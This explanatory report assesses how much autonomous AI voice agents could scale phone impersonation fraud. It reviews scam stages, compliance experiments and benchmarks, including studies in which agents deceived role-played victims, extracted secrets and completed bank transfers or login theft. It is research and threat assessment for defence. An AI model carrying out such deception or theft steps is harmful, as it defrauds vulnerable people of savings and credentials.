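# How much autonomous voice agents could scale phone fraud

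## How phone impersonation scams work and what a voice agent does

An impersonation scam is a fraud in which the criminal poses as a bank, an official, a company or a relative. Security specialists call it voice phishing, or vishing, when the criminal uses a phone call to obtain money, passwords or access. On a call, the criminal can answer questions, calm doubts and hurry the victim along. But calling takes more labour than emailing, because a caller can talk to only one person at a time, while one email can go to thousands. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason voice phishing is harder to scale than email phishing, despite its higher success rate.

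Voice agents could loosen that limit. A voice agent is an AI system that listens and speaks in real time, decides what to say, and can use software tools such as a web browser. Companies already use them on customer-service lines. How much they could increase fraud depends on how much of a scam is talking and who does the rest of the work.

In the best-known kind of impersonation scam, criminals pose as police or bank staff and talk someone into making a payment. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, records 6,016 such cases in 2025, with losses of £55.5 million. The number of cases was about a fifth of the 29,406 recorded in 2021, and UK Finance thinks warnings to customers probably caused the fall. Lloyds' *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* (2026), which has newer figures from one large bank, puts the average loss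 to impersonation scams over the past year at £3,516, up 10%. It also reports more cases of bank and police impersonation, even though impersonation scams as a whole fell by 3%. UK Finance sorts its cases by the story the criminal told and the way the victim paid, so its totals don't show how many of the callers were machines.

### The five stages of a phone scam

Criminologists often study a fraud by writing its "crime script", an ordered list of the steps offenders take. Leclerc and Morgenthaler (2023), in *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, reviewed 19 such studies and found three elements that recur across frauds: communicating with the victim, recruiting helpers, and using money mules (people whose accounts receive and pass on stolen money). A phone scam divides naturally into five stages: obtaining targets, reaching them, persuading them, carrying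 out the theft, and cashing out, which means turning a payment or stolen access into money the criminals can keep.

Ruth Hallam, an invented victim, is 67 and banks with a British high-street bank. Before anyone rings her, the criminals need her number, the name of her bank and enough detail to sound genuine. They often get these from data breaches and earlier scams, and this stage is already mostly automated. One voice phishing crew profiled by the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) drew most of its targets from a few data breaches related to cryptocurrency, including two at a maker of cryptocurrency wallets. Its software then looked up each person's date of birth, addresses and relatives. Some tools of this kind also rank targets by the value of their homes.

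A phone scammer can falsify the caller ID so that the victim sees her bank's own number. The person calling may be a hired worker. Okta's *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* (2026) draws on material the login-security company obtained from inside a criminal platform that targets company logins, not bank customers. The platform's callers have a phone account, a tool for looking up contacts and a limited mailer. They can't see the passwords they help to steal, and managers can easily replace them.

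The caller tells Ruth that thieves have got into her account and that she must move her savings to a "safe account", which the criminals control. Lloyds (2026) warns that some callers also say the bank's own staff are in on the fraud, and coach the victim to lie if a real employee asks about the payment. In some operations, the caller then hands the persuaded victim to a "closer", a senior scam worker who extracts the money. Transparency International Georgia's *Georgian Dream and Scam Call Centers in Georgia* (2026) describes this division of labour in investment fraud, where a junior agent gets a first deposit of about $250 and a senior agent then tries to get the victim's life savings.

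Ruth opens her banking app and makes three transfers totalling £9,200. (UK Finance's totals for 2025 average about three payments and £9,200 per case.) Because she makes the transfers herself, the criminals don't need access to her account. In other versions, the victim gives up a password and a one-time code, and a criminal logs in and moves the money. In the crew that KrebsOnSecurity profiled, an "operator" steered the victim through fake login pages and a "drainer" emptied the accounts. In a third version, which needs no bank account, the victim buys gift cards and gives the caller the codes.

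Ruth's £9,200 arrives in a bank account that a student has agreed to lend out. In Australia, syndicates recruit these money mules through social media, chat apps and campus visits, and offer several hundred dollars for the use of an account, according to AAP's *Too good to be true*. The student sends the money on, or someone withdraws it. In the Dutch phishing cases that Leclerc and Morgenthaler summarise, offenders withdrew the money from cash machines or bought goods such as cars and resold them. Using Lloyds data on known mules, RUSI's *Following the Fraud* found that digital banks and other newer payment firms receive a disproportionate share of the onward transfers.

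Eurojust's *Fraudulent call centres in Ukraine rolled up* (2025) describes a network of about 100 people who worked for a share of the proceeds. Some made calls, some forged police and bank certificates, and some collected cash from victims in person. Investigators know of more than 400 victims, who lost over €10 million. A voice agent would most directly replace the callers, but it would not collect cash in person.

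### How a voice agent works

Developers build voice agents in two ways. The older design is a chain of separate programs, which *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) calls a cascade. A phone service connects the call and passes on the other person's voice. A speech recogniser turns that sound into text. A language model reads the text, together with its instructions and the conversation so far, and writes a reply. A speech synthesiser turns the reply into sound, which the phone service sends to the other person. The cycle repeats until one side hangs up. Figueiredo and colleagues built their 2024 test system, ViKing, this way from commercial services that anyone could buy.

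In the newer design, a single model such as OpenAI's GPT-Live takes in speech and produces speech, with no text stage in between. Many of these models are "full-duplex", meaning they keep listening while they speak, so the other person can interrupt them. A cascade still has advantages for developers, who can inspect the text at each step and replace individual parts.

Unlike a program that only talks, either kind of agent can also operate software. During the conversation, the language model can issue commands to look up a record, fill in a form or open a web page, and use the result in its next sentence.

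People easily confuse voice agents with two older techniques, robocalls and voice cloning. A robocall plays a recording. It can reach huge numbers of people, but it cannot answer a question its makers did not foresee, so a criminal who uses one still needs a person to take over once a victim shows interest. Voice cloning uses a sample of a particular person's voice to synthesize speech that sounds like them. It affects only how a caller sounds, not what the caller says. A human criminal can speak through a cloned voice, and an agent can work without one. ViKing, for example, used ready-made voices from a supplier's library. Cloning matters most when the victim knows the voice, as when the caller poses as a grandson. It matters less in Ruth's case, because she has never heard the man from her bank before.

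### Why delay and mishearing matter

A caller who pauses too long before every answer sounds wrong. In a cascade, the delays of the separate programs add up, although developers shorten the total by starting each program before the previous one finishes. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) measured about 0.755 seconds before the first sound of a reply from a cascade and about 0.702 from a native speech model, so the choice of design makes little difference to the delay. Commercial systems were somewhat slower in *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which simulated calls with noise, accents and interruptions. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI took between 0.90 and 1.15 seconds on a measure that averages the wait before a reply with the time an agent takes to stop talking when interrupted.

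The models differed far more in turn-taking than in speed. The xAI model interrupted the simulated customer nearly once per turn. OpenAI's model rarely interrupted, but it reacted to almost every cough, murmur of agreement or remark to someone else in the room. A suspicious victim might notice either behavior.

Tool use adds a longer pause. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) reports that an agent running on a mobile device took a median of 5.79 seconds to respond, or 4.60 seconds when it started likely tool requests while the user was still speaking. Waits this long would spoil small talk, but they may matter less in a call that claims to come from a bank, since real bank staff also ask customers to hold while a screen loads.

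Mishearing is the more serious fault, because a password with one wrong character is useless. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial speech-to-speech systems in simulated calls with telephone-quality sound and background noise. The systems misheard about one spoken credential in six, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1, had an error rate of 10.4%. Ray and colleagues found that agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them out. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024), transcription errors caused most of the failures in many of the scams tested. *DuplexWorld* did not include GPT-Live, and both 2026 benchmarks used synthetic customers, so the best current system's error rate on real calls could be lower or higher.

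How much this protects people depends on the scam. An agent that has to log in with a password spoken over the phone will often fail on the first attempt and have to ask again. In Ruth's case, the agent wouldn't need to hear a secret, because she types the payment into her own app. The same is true when the victim enters a password on a fake login page. Poor speech recognition therefore makes the conversation clumsier, but it hinders the theft mainly when the victim says the credentials aloud.

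### Three degrees of automation

The term "AI scam call" can refer to three degrees of automation, which differ in the jobs people still do. In the lowest, AI helps a human caller, for instance by suggesting answers, translating or disguising the voice. In the middle, an AI agent dials and persuades, then hands a willing victim to a human closer or passes captured details to someone who carries out the theft. The highest is end-to-end automation, in which every stage, from choosing a target to receiving usable money, runs without a person.

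| Stage | AI helps a human caller | AI holds the call, a human finishes | End-to-end automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining targets | Person with software | Person with software | AI |
| Reaching them | Person | AI | AI |
| Persuading them | Person with AI help | AI, sometimes followed by a closer | AI |
| Carrying out the theft | Person | Person | AI |
| Cash-out | Person | Person | AI |

Neither of the two systems from 2024 did everything in the last column. ViKing placed the call and held the conversation, but an operator had to supply the phone number and the background on the victim, and the system stopped after reporting what it had learned. The agents of Fang and colleagues carried out later steps of the theft by operating real websites, including a bank's, but a researcher played a victim who believed everything, so the experiment did not test persuasion. Neither study dealt with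 money mules.

Safe-account scams are hard to classify as either the middle or the highest degree, because the victim makes the transfer and the agent can complete the theft by talking, without using software tools. An operation could then automate the middle three stages and still need people for cash-out, to recruit mules and maintain a supply of accounts that banks have not yet blocked. Even though the victim would never have spoken to a person, the operation would not be automated end to end.

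### Uplift

Uplift is the extra fraud that becomes possible or profitable with AI, compared with the tools and labour criminals already have. A demonstration that an agent can defraud somebody does not measure uplift. Suppose a criminal group uses an agent to make 1,000 calls and ten people pay. If hired callers would have obtained ten payments from the same list, the agent has added no victims. It would add some only if its calls were cheaper or easier to arrange, so that the group could call people it would otherwise have left alone. Even free calls would add very little if the group had only enough mule accounts for ten payments.

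Much of the work in phone scams is already automated. Software compiles the target lists, and the platform that Okta examined sets up a new fake login site within minutes. Managers treat the callers who do the remaining work as interchangeable labour, which suggests that replacing them saves less than one might expect.

Hired callers also cause problems, though. The crews that KrebsOnSecurity described tend to break up after a few weeks, when one member steals from the others. The Ukrainian network had to bring in recruits from the Czech Republic, Latvia, Lithuania and elsewhere to defraud people in those countries. A group using a voice agent would not have to give it a share of the money, and if the agent spoke good Latvian, the group would not need to find a Latvian. Comparing only how often humans and agents persuade people would miss these gains.

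The baseline for judging what a voice agent adds also changes as criminals' tools improve. Okta judges it likely that the platform's author built it with substantial help from AI coding tools, so the baseline probably already includes some AI. The fair comparison is with a hired caller who has the breach data, falsified caller ID and ready-made login pages that such crews use today. A study that compared a voice agent with a caller who had only a telephone and a paper script would overstate the agent's contribution.

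## Whether people comply with an AI caller

A criminal group that replaces its hired callers with a voice agent gains little if people hang up on the machine. The cleanest test would compare a current voice agent with an experienced scammer, each calling similar people who weren't expecting a call. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and it would be hard to run ethically. Researchers have instead used recordings, role-play, text chats and harmless requests, and found compliance rates from under 4% to 77%. The rates vary mostly because the studies differed in what they counted as compliance and in how people came to take part.

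### What people say they would do

The largest experiment on AI scam calls used recordings. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) recruited 4,100 people to represent American adults who use the internet, and randomly assigned each to one of 37 conditions, with about 110 people per condition. Each person heard one recorded call or read a transcript of it, rated the caller on five-point scales, and said whether they would do what the caller asked.

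The researchers used five stories: an account-support call from Mastercard, another from Gmail, a request for a donation, a call about a grandmother and the police, and a call from a sister in distress. They used artificial voices from six systems (Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs), with human voices as a baseline.

Overall, 16.5% of people complied with the AI callers, but the study counted both "yes" and "unsure" as compliance. On a real call, someone who answered "unsure" might hang up and check with a relative, or might be persuaded, since a live caller, unlike a recording, can respond to doubts. The 16.5% is therefore a poor forecast of how many people would pay, and could be too high or too low.

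The differences between the stories are more useful. The sister in distress, whose voice the researchers had cloned with ElevenLabs, did best, at 36.1%. The two account-support calls did worst, and there was no significant difference between them. Compared with the Mastercard call, the odds of compliance were about three times as high for the donation request, 3.1 times for the grandmother and 5.33 times for the sister. (Odds are the number of people who comply divided by the number who don't, so 5.33 times the odds means fewer than 5.33 times as many people. Working back from 36.1% puts the Mastercard call at roughly one person in ten.)

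The experiment can't show whether voice cloning produced the sister call's 36.1%, because that call differed from the others in its story as well as its voice. The researchers also made the recordings in advance, so participants had to imagine that a stranger's voice belonged to their sister. The experiment therefore left out the case in which cloning matters most, a voice the victim knows. A moving story seems to account for much of the compliance no matter who tells it, since a human voice asking for a donation, with no relative involved, reached 32.6%, and a human voice telling the grandmother story reached 24.1%.

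The best artificial voices roughly matched the human ones. In ordinary recordings with no scam in them, listeners found Sesame's voice as human-like as a real person's, and the same was true of the ElevenLabs clone. Once the recordings contained a scam, ratings of the AI callers fell on every scale, and they fell for transcripts too, so it was the request that put people off, more than any flaw in the sound. Sesame and ElevenLabs did about as well as the human voices in many of the comparisons and occasionally better. Heiding and colleagues don't claim that AI callers have superhuman powers of persuasion, and they place the main risk in cheap automation. (Four of the eight authors work at Meta, whose own Llama voice listeners found less human-like than Sesame's.)

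Listeners rated the caller's sentiment, persuasiveness, trustworthiness and human-likeness. Persuasiveness best predicted whether they would comply, both when they took the caller for a person and when they took it for a machine. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the four ratings were correlated, and because each listener supplied both the ratings and the answer about complying, so anyone inclined to comply would naturally rate the caller as persuasive. Still, the finding fits the results for the different stories and suggests that criminals gain more from a good pretext than from a perfect voice.

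The researchers also interviewed 12 people. Several said that the sound of the AI calls made them suspicious, while the same words seemed less artificial in writing.

### Live calls with paid role-players

In a live call, the person who answers can ask questions, which the caller may fail to answer convincingly. The main experiment with live calls is from 2024, when Figueiredo and colleagues tested their ViKing system. They paid 240 people to play the secretary of an invented company and gave each a fact sheet that mixed public information with secrets. Each secretary then took three calls from ViKing, in random order. Two had innocent purposes, such as delivering a parcel. In the other, ViKing tried to obtain one of three made-up secrets: the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's password or the secretary's Social Security number.

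Of the 240 participants, 124 (52%) disclosed the secret. The researchers split the participants into four groups of 60 and warned each group more strongly than the last. In the first group, which was told only to play a secretary and be professional, 46 people (77%) disclosed the secret. That fell to 35 (58%) in the second group, which was told that secretaries shouldn't give sensitive information to unknown callers, and to 23 (38%) in the third, which also saw examples of such information. In the last group, which was told that criminals had already attacked the company by phone, 20 people (33%) disclosed the secret. More people disclosed the chief executive's number (49 of 80) than the password (35 of 80).

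These results may not fully carry over to a real office, or to someone at home like Ruth Hallam. The secrets belonged to nobody, so participants lost nothing by giving them away, and the role they were playing called for helpfulness. One participant handed over the chief executive's number, then remarked that their real employer, an IT company, never gives that number out. The same person could be less careful in the experiment than at work, which is a good reason to think 77% is too high for real employees.

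The effect of the warnings is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Telling a role-player that a good secretary keeps secrets both warns them about crime and instructs them on how to play the role. The fall from 77% to 33% reflects both, so a bank that warned its customers shouldn't expect the same improvement.

Dropout may also have skewed the sample, because 801 of the 1,099 volunteers who opened the study never finished it. The researchers think many had only reserved a place while they did other surveys, which is common on recruitment sites. But if people who dislike unexpected calls were also more likely to leave, the remaining 240 would have been more compliant than average.

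Other details suggest that the success rate could have been higher. Of the 116 people who didn't give ViKing the secret, 48 put it off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email, and ViKing then hung up. A more persistent caller might have persuaded some of them. ViKing was also slow to reply. In a quarter of its calls, the average wait was longer than 2.1 seconds, and participants complained of lag and being talked over. The systems that Ray and colleagues tested in 2026 are faster, although some still interrupt.

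Participants who found ViKing's voices realistic were more likely to disclose secrets, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Later improvements in speech may therefore have raised the compliance rate only modestly. Figueiredo and colleagues also found that longer calls succeeded less often, and they suggest that time gives people more chances to notice the fraud. Part of the reason may be that ViKing ended the call once it had obtained the information, which made successful calls shorter.

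### AI against human persuaders

ViKing was not compared with human callers, so its 52% figure doesn't show whether an agent does better or worse than the callers it would replace. The best evidence that compares the two directly comes from written messages.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which the scammer befriends someone by text for weeks and then proposes a fake investment. Participants chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. When the AI asked, 46% of participants installed it, compared with 18% when the human asked. Participants also gave the AI higher trust scores and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

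This is the most striking result in favour of AI, but also one of the least secure. Only 22 people completed the trial, most of them from one university's circle, so the gap amounts to about six people. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game from the human and a productivity tool from the AI, and some participants may have had more use for the productivity tool. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who took part as part of their ordinary work duties. Unlike scam workers, they did not have months of practice or face threats over a quota. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably have done better than these recruits.

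Texting also helped the AI. The agent waited before sending a message, sometimes for minutes, because people texting between other tasks do the same, but a caller can't wait that long. When the agent forgot a participant's name, it apologised for being forgetful and carried on. A voice agent could try the same excuse, but it would be much less convincing from a caller who claimed to be from the victim's bank with her details on the screen.

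*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against far stronger opponents. This experiment also used typed messages, although people sometimes cite it as evidence about persuasion in general. Its test with real money comes closest to fraud. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Participants chatted with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, typically for ten minutes, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more.

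Much of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Scammers also benefit from larger payments, but persuading someone to give a real charity 60p of a bonus she has just received is very different from persuading her to move her savings because a stranger told her to.

The more important finding for phone fraud is that the AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more, and faster. In earlier rounds of the same research, on political opinions, it beat champion debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 percentage points to nothing. It also made about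 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims changed more minds.

A voice agent can't use this advantage on the phone. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. Humans and machines also talk at about the same speed. If volume explains most of the AI's lead, a voice agent should persuade about as well as a skilled person. This is an inference, because the researchers slowed the AI only in the contests about opinions, not the one about donations, and speech differs from text in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether humans would do better or worse if they could speak. The canvassers talk to people for a living, so having to type probably put them at some disadvantage.

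An AI that only matched skilled humans would still matter, because callers as good as champion debaters are rare and an agent can make many copies of itself. People in the experiment were also largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the listener felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. The AI's influence faded, and four and a half months later the researchers could find no effect on a new decision about donating. That matters less to a thief than to a charity that wants loyal supporters, because the thief only needs the influence to last for the ten minutes of the conversation.

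AI has also done about as well as human experts at writing phishing emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested personalised emails on 101 people in four groups. The click rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote alone, 56% for AI with human help, and 12% for the control group. With around 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between AI and human experts, but it showed no sign of a large one in either direction.

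### Recognising an AI voice

There is only poor evidence that people can recognise a machine caller, or that recognising one leads them to refuse its requests, so a convincing voice may not matter a great deal.

In the experiment with recordings, Heiding and colleagues found that listeners correctly labelled AI voices as AI 70.3% of the time, but correctly labelled human voices only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the recording. Listeners were suspicious of human voices too, so the 70.3% figure overstates how well they could tell the two apart. Sesame's voice was the hardest to detect, at 66.3%. People who read transcripts were right 53.0% of the time. People who often used AI did no better than people who never used it, identifying 51.2% of AI voices compared with 54.4%.

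In a much smaller test, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) had 22 people listen to 16 clips of scam calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long. Half came from two human speakers and half from two synthetic voices, with the same wording in both halves. Listeners correctly identified the voice as human or synthetic 37.5% of the time. The paper describes this as worse than guessing, but the comparison with 50% is unfair because participants could also answer "unsure", which the researchers marked as wrong.

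Listeners in the same study had almost no ability to tell AI voices from human ones on a fairer measure, which corrects for a habit of favouring one answer. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Listeners said they took pauses, stumbles and "um" as signs of a real person, but the researchers had scripted these for both the AI and the human speakers. Participants who had attended security awareness programmes misjudged 9.6 clips on average, against 10 for the whole group.

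These were stock voices. Cloned voices may be no easier to detect. PYMNTS's *Scientists Say AI Voices Now Match Humans* reports on an experiment with 80 samples in which people couldn't distinguish clones from genuine speech. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* describes an experiment in which warnings left listeners no better at telling AI from human voices, but made them more cautious and less inclined to assume that a Scottish-sounding AI voice belonged to a real person. That caution probably does more to prevent fraud than better detection would have.

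Recognising that a caller is an AI doesn't reliably protect people. After the ViKing calls, 82% of participants said they had realised immediately or within a few exchanges that the caller was an AI, yet 52% had given away the secret. Some probably overstated how early they noticed, because the researchers asked only after revealing the truth. In the WhatsApp trial, 20 of 22 people correctly identified the AI partner once they knew there was one, but nearly all of those who had suspected it during the week had dismissed the suspicion. Gressel and colleagues attribute the correct identifications to hindsight.

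But people also have good reason to keep talking to an artificial voice, since honest companies use voice agents too. Some of the listeners in Bhatti's experiment labelled clips as AI because they expected banks to use automated calls. If Ruth recognised a synthetic voice, she might simply assume that her bank had automated its calls.

### Calls that nobody was expecting

The people in the experiments with recordings, role-play and chat had all agreed to take part and were paying at least some attention. A real target may be cooking or at work when the phone rings, and may not answer. The best measurement of that difference predates today's voice agents. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues called the work phones of 3,000 Arizona State University staff without warning them, with an ethics board's approval.

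The calls played recorded messages, with no AI or conversation. The message asked the listener to press 1 and then enter the last four digits of their Social Security number. The system recorded that someone had pressed a key but didn't store the digits. Of the 3,000 people, 256 (8.5%) pressed 1 and 148 (4.9%) went on to enter something. Some entered false numbers, so the researchers subtracted those who said afterwards that the scam hadn't convinced them. That left 111 people (3.7%), whom they called "possibly tricked".

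The 3.7% is far below ViKing's 52%. Much of the gap arises because the 3.7% is a share of all the numbers dialled, and most of the calls reached voicemail. Among the people who pressed 1, 58% went on to enter digits. Most people were lost before they heard the request, at a stage that laboratory studies skip by paying everyone to listen. An estimate of victims per thousand calls has to include that stage, because a voice agent can't persuade someone who doesn't pick up.

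In the field experiment, as in the newer studies, the story mattered. The researchers tried ten versions of the call, each on 300 people. With the same synthetic voice and local area code, a threat of a lawsuit from the tax authority possibly tricked 2.0% of people, and a warning about withheld pay, supposedly from the university, possibly tricked 7.0%. When the phone also displayed a plausible department name, the figure for the pay warning rose to 10.3%, though that increase could have been chance. The least successful version, about an unclaimed tax refund, caught one person in 300.

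Using a synthetic voice instead of a recorded human one made no statistically significant difference. Six people out of 300 possibly fell for the human voice, and two fell for the synthetic one. With numbers this small, the test could have detected only a large effect.

Real targets also talk to each other. Within five hours of the first call, the university's journalism school had emailed a warning to all its staff, and the telephone office had begun blocking some of the calls because they were overloading the lines. Such responses would hinder a voice agent that called everyone in one organisation, however well it spoke, but they can't occur in an experiment where each participant sits alone at a computer.

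It is unclear whether a voice agent would have beaten 3.7% on the same phones. Unlike a recording, it could have replied to people's doubts, but a long pause or an odd answer could also have made them suspicious. Newer trials of live AI calls could settle this, but none since ViKing seems to have tested a current voice agent on people who had no warning.

There is even less evidence on older people, the victims most people have in mind. Age made no statistically significant difference to whether ViKing's participants disclosed the secret, but they were 37 on average and the oldest was 68, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of people in their seventies and eighties. The closest test with older adults used email. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims? (2025)*, researchers sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California and tracked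 who opened the links. Clicking a link takes a second, whereas Ruth would have to stay on the line with a stranger through three bank transfers. No experiment has measured how many people her age would do that for an AI caller.

Because the studies counted such different things, their rates can't be ranked against one another.

| Study | Who took part | Medium | What counted as compliance | How far it transfers to real victims |
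|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, on voice | 4,100 US adults | Recordings and transcripts | Answering "yes" or "unsure": 16.5% | Poor guide to how many would pay, better guide to which stories work |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | 240 paid role-players | Live AI phone calls | Giving away an invented secret: 52% | Real conversation, but the rate is probably too high because nothing was at stake |
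| Gressel and colleagues | 22 people, mostly from one university's circle | WhatsApp text over seven days | Installing a harmless app: 46% for the AI, 18% for humans | Little bearing on phone calls, and the human partners were novices |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donation test | 2,888 online participants | Typed chat | Giving part of a £1 bonus: 21.3p more with AI, 6.6p more with canvassers | Real money, but a tiny sum for a genuine charity |
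| Heiding and colleagues, on email | 101 people | Email | Clicking a link: 54% for both AI and human experts | Covers only the first step of a fraud |
| Bhatti and colleagues | 22 listeners | Clips of 10 to 15 seconds | None; listeners identified the type of voice, and 37.5% of answers were right | Bears on recognition only |
| Tu and colleagues | 3,000 university staff | Unannounced recorded calls | Entering digits, minus those who said they were unconvinced: 3.7% | Closest to real conditions, but without AI or conversation |

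## Whether agents can carry out the steps of a theft

Some victims, like Ruth Hallam, move the money themselves. When a victim gives up a password instead, someone else has to log in, enter the bank's security code, find the transfer page and send the money, preferably while the victim is still on the line. A voice agent working alone would have to do this while keeping up the conversation.

### The 2024 experiment

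In October 2024, Fang and colleagues published the first direct test of whether an agent could carry out the steps of a theft. They connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a web browser and had it attempt five scams, five times each. A researcher played the trusting victim, and the team checked the result of each attempt on the real websites. They counted a stolen password only if it worked at login, and a bank transfer only if the money moved.

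| Scam | Website | Successes in five attempts | Actions per success | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | Bank of America | 1 (20%) | 26 | 183 |
| Gift card, posing as the tax authority | Google Play | 1 (20%) | 13 | 86 |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | MyMonero | 2 (40%) | 16 | 122 |
| Stealing a social media login | Instagram | 2 (40%) | 4 | 77 |
| Stealing an email login | Gmail | 3 (60%) | 5 | 112 |

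Of the 25 attempts, 9 succeeded (36%). The action counts and times cover only successful attempts, so the bank transfer figures describe a single call. In that call, the agent took six actions to enter the username and password, and another 20 after the victim read out the security code. Five of those 20 failed, including two attempts to fill in the amount, and the agent had to try again. Recovering from five mistakes in a three-minute call was more impressive for a 2024 model than the 20% success rate for bank transfers suggests.

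The Gmail scam failed mainly when the agent misheard the username or password, but it got the other steps right. The bank's website was harder to use, and the agent also made mistakes operating it.

The experiment showed that an agent could complete the transfer, but five attempts are far too few to measure a success rate. With one success in five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%, or from one call in 200 to more than two in three. The results are also too few to show that Gmail was easier than the bank, because the interval for three successes in five is 15% to 95%, which overlaps most of the bank's.

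Pooling all 25 attempts narrows the interval to between 18% and 57%, but the 36% success rate is an average over five very different tasks, so it depends on which ones the researchers chose. They left out two scams from their original list because those needed fewer steps. Including them would probably have raised the average.

### Scam dialogues with simulated victims

The victim in that experiment never resisted, but some of those in *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) did. All were simple programs, scripted to be compliant, skeptical or cautious. The paper's agent divides a scam into smaller goals, remembers what the victim has said, and changes its plan when the victim objects. Badhe ran it with GPT-4, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3 70B on five stories, including a Medicare check, a lottery prize and a job offer.

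Across 300 conversations, the rate of "full success" ranged from 43% to 74%, depending on the model and the story. All three models did worst when they posed as police or government officials. Full success meant completing four subtasks without refusing or losing track of the conversation. In the lottery story, these were announcing the prize, making it seem genuine, asking for personal details and asking for a fee. An agent could therefore achieve full success without anyone paying. Some failures occurred because the model refused, not because it lacked the ability.

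The exact percentages deserve little weight. Badhe reports 20 conversations for each combination of model and story, so every percentage should be a multiple of five, but 13 of the 15 full-success rates are not.

*ScamAgents* adds evidence that models from 2025 and earlier could pursue a deceptive plan over many turns while a scripted skeptic raised objections. Five human raters judged its dialogues only slightly less persuasive than transcripts of real scam calls. But the script could include only objections its writer had anticipated, and a real target could also ask a relative for advice. The system could turn its text into speech, but the experiments used only text, and the agent did not place calls, open bank websites or take money.

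### What voice agents can do on service calls now

The models in both studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2024 experiment with newer ones. The best substitutes are benchmarks of lawful work: customer-service calls, online shopping, form-filling and office tasks. These test the two skills at which the 2024 agents failed, hearing details correctly and operating websites, but they don't measure fraud.

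The most useful benchmark for voice agents is τ-Voice, by Ray and colleagues, which also supplied the earlier figures on delay. In its 278 tasks, simulated customers call to change a flight, return a purchase or sort out a phone plan. The agent passes only if the company's database is correct at the end. With background noise and varied accents, voice models released up to February 2026 completed 26% to 38% of the tasks, while GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%.

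Voice agents have since almost caught up. Ray and colleagues report that the best voice score rose from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for one released in April 2026. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists a newer result of 81.7% for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 working with GPT-6 Astra.

Developers have paired two models to deal with the awkward silence while an agent uses its tools. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a speech model that keeps the conversation going while a stronger text model reasons and operates software in the background. The speech model also works over phone lines. The agent in the 2024 experiment had to use one model for both talking and operating software.

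Wang and colleagues raised the number of completed tasks from 29 to 192 out of 278 by changing only the software that coordinates the speech model and the background model. Their system scored 69.2% with a small speech model that anyone can download, roughly what the best commercial voice model had scored in April. A criminal group that avoided the leading companies' products would therefore be some months behind them, if it could match the researchers' engineering.

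The scores also depend on who runs the test. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 52.1% for an xAI model that scored 67% on the benchmark's own leaderboard. A 15-point gap between two systems may therefore come from differences in testing, but a rise from 30% to 82% is too large to explain this way.

Mishearing remains a problem for voice agents. Sierra, the company behind τ-Voice, calls authentication the bottleneck, because once an agent gets a name or email address wrong, every later step fails. The best system that Bhosale and colleagues tested misheard about 10% of spoken credentials. If a bank login needs a username, a password and a code, and the agent has an independent 10% chance of mishearing each, it would mishear at least one in about 27% of calls.

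τ-Voice is easier than theft in one important respect. The company that deploys a service agent gives it ready-made commands for looking up an order or changing a booking. A criminal's agent would have to use the bank's public website, which the bank designed for human customers and defends against intruders.

### Agents on real websites

Agents now handle simple, undefended websites well. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise AI agents by how they browse, tested several on purpose-built sites where they had to book a flight, shop and use a forum. All of them completed every task, usually within three minutes, although one took up to ten minutes to book the flight.

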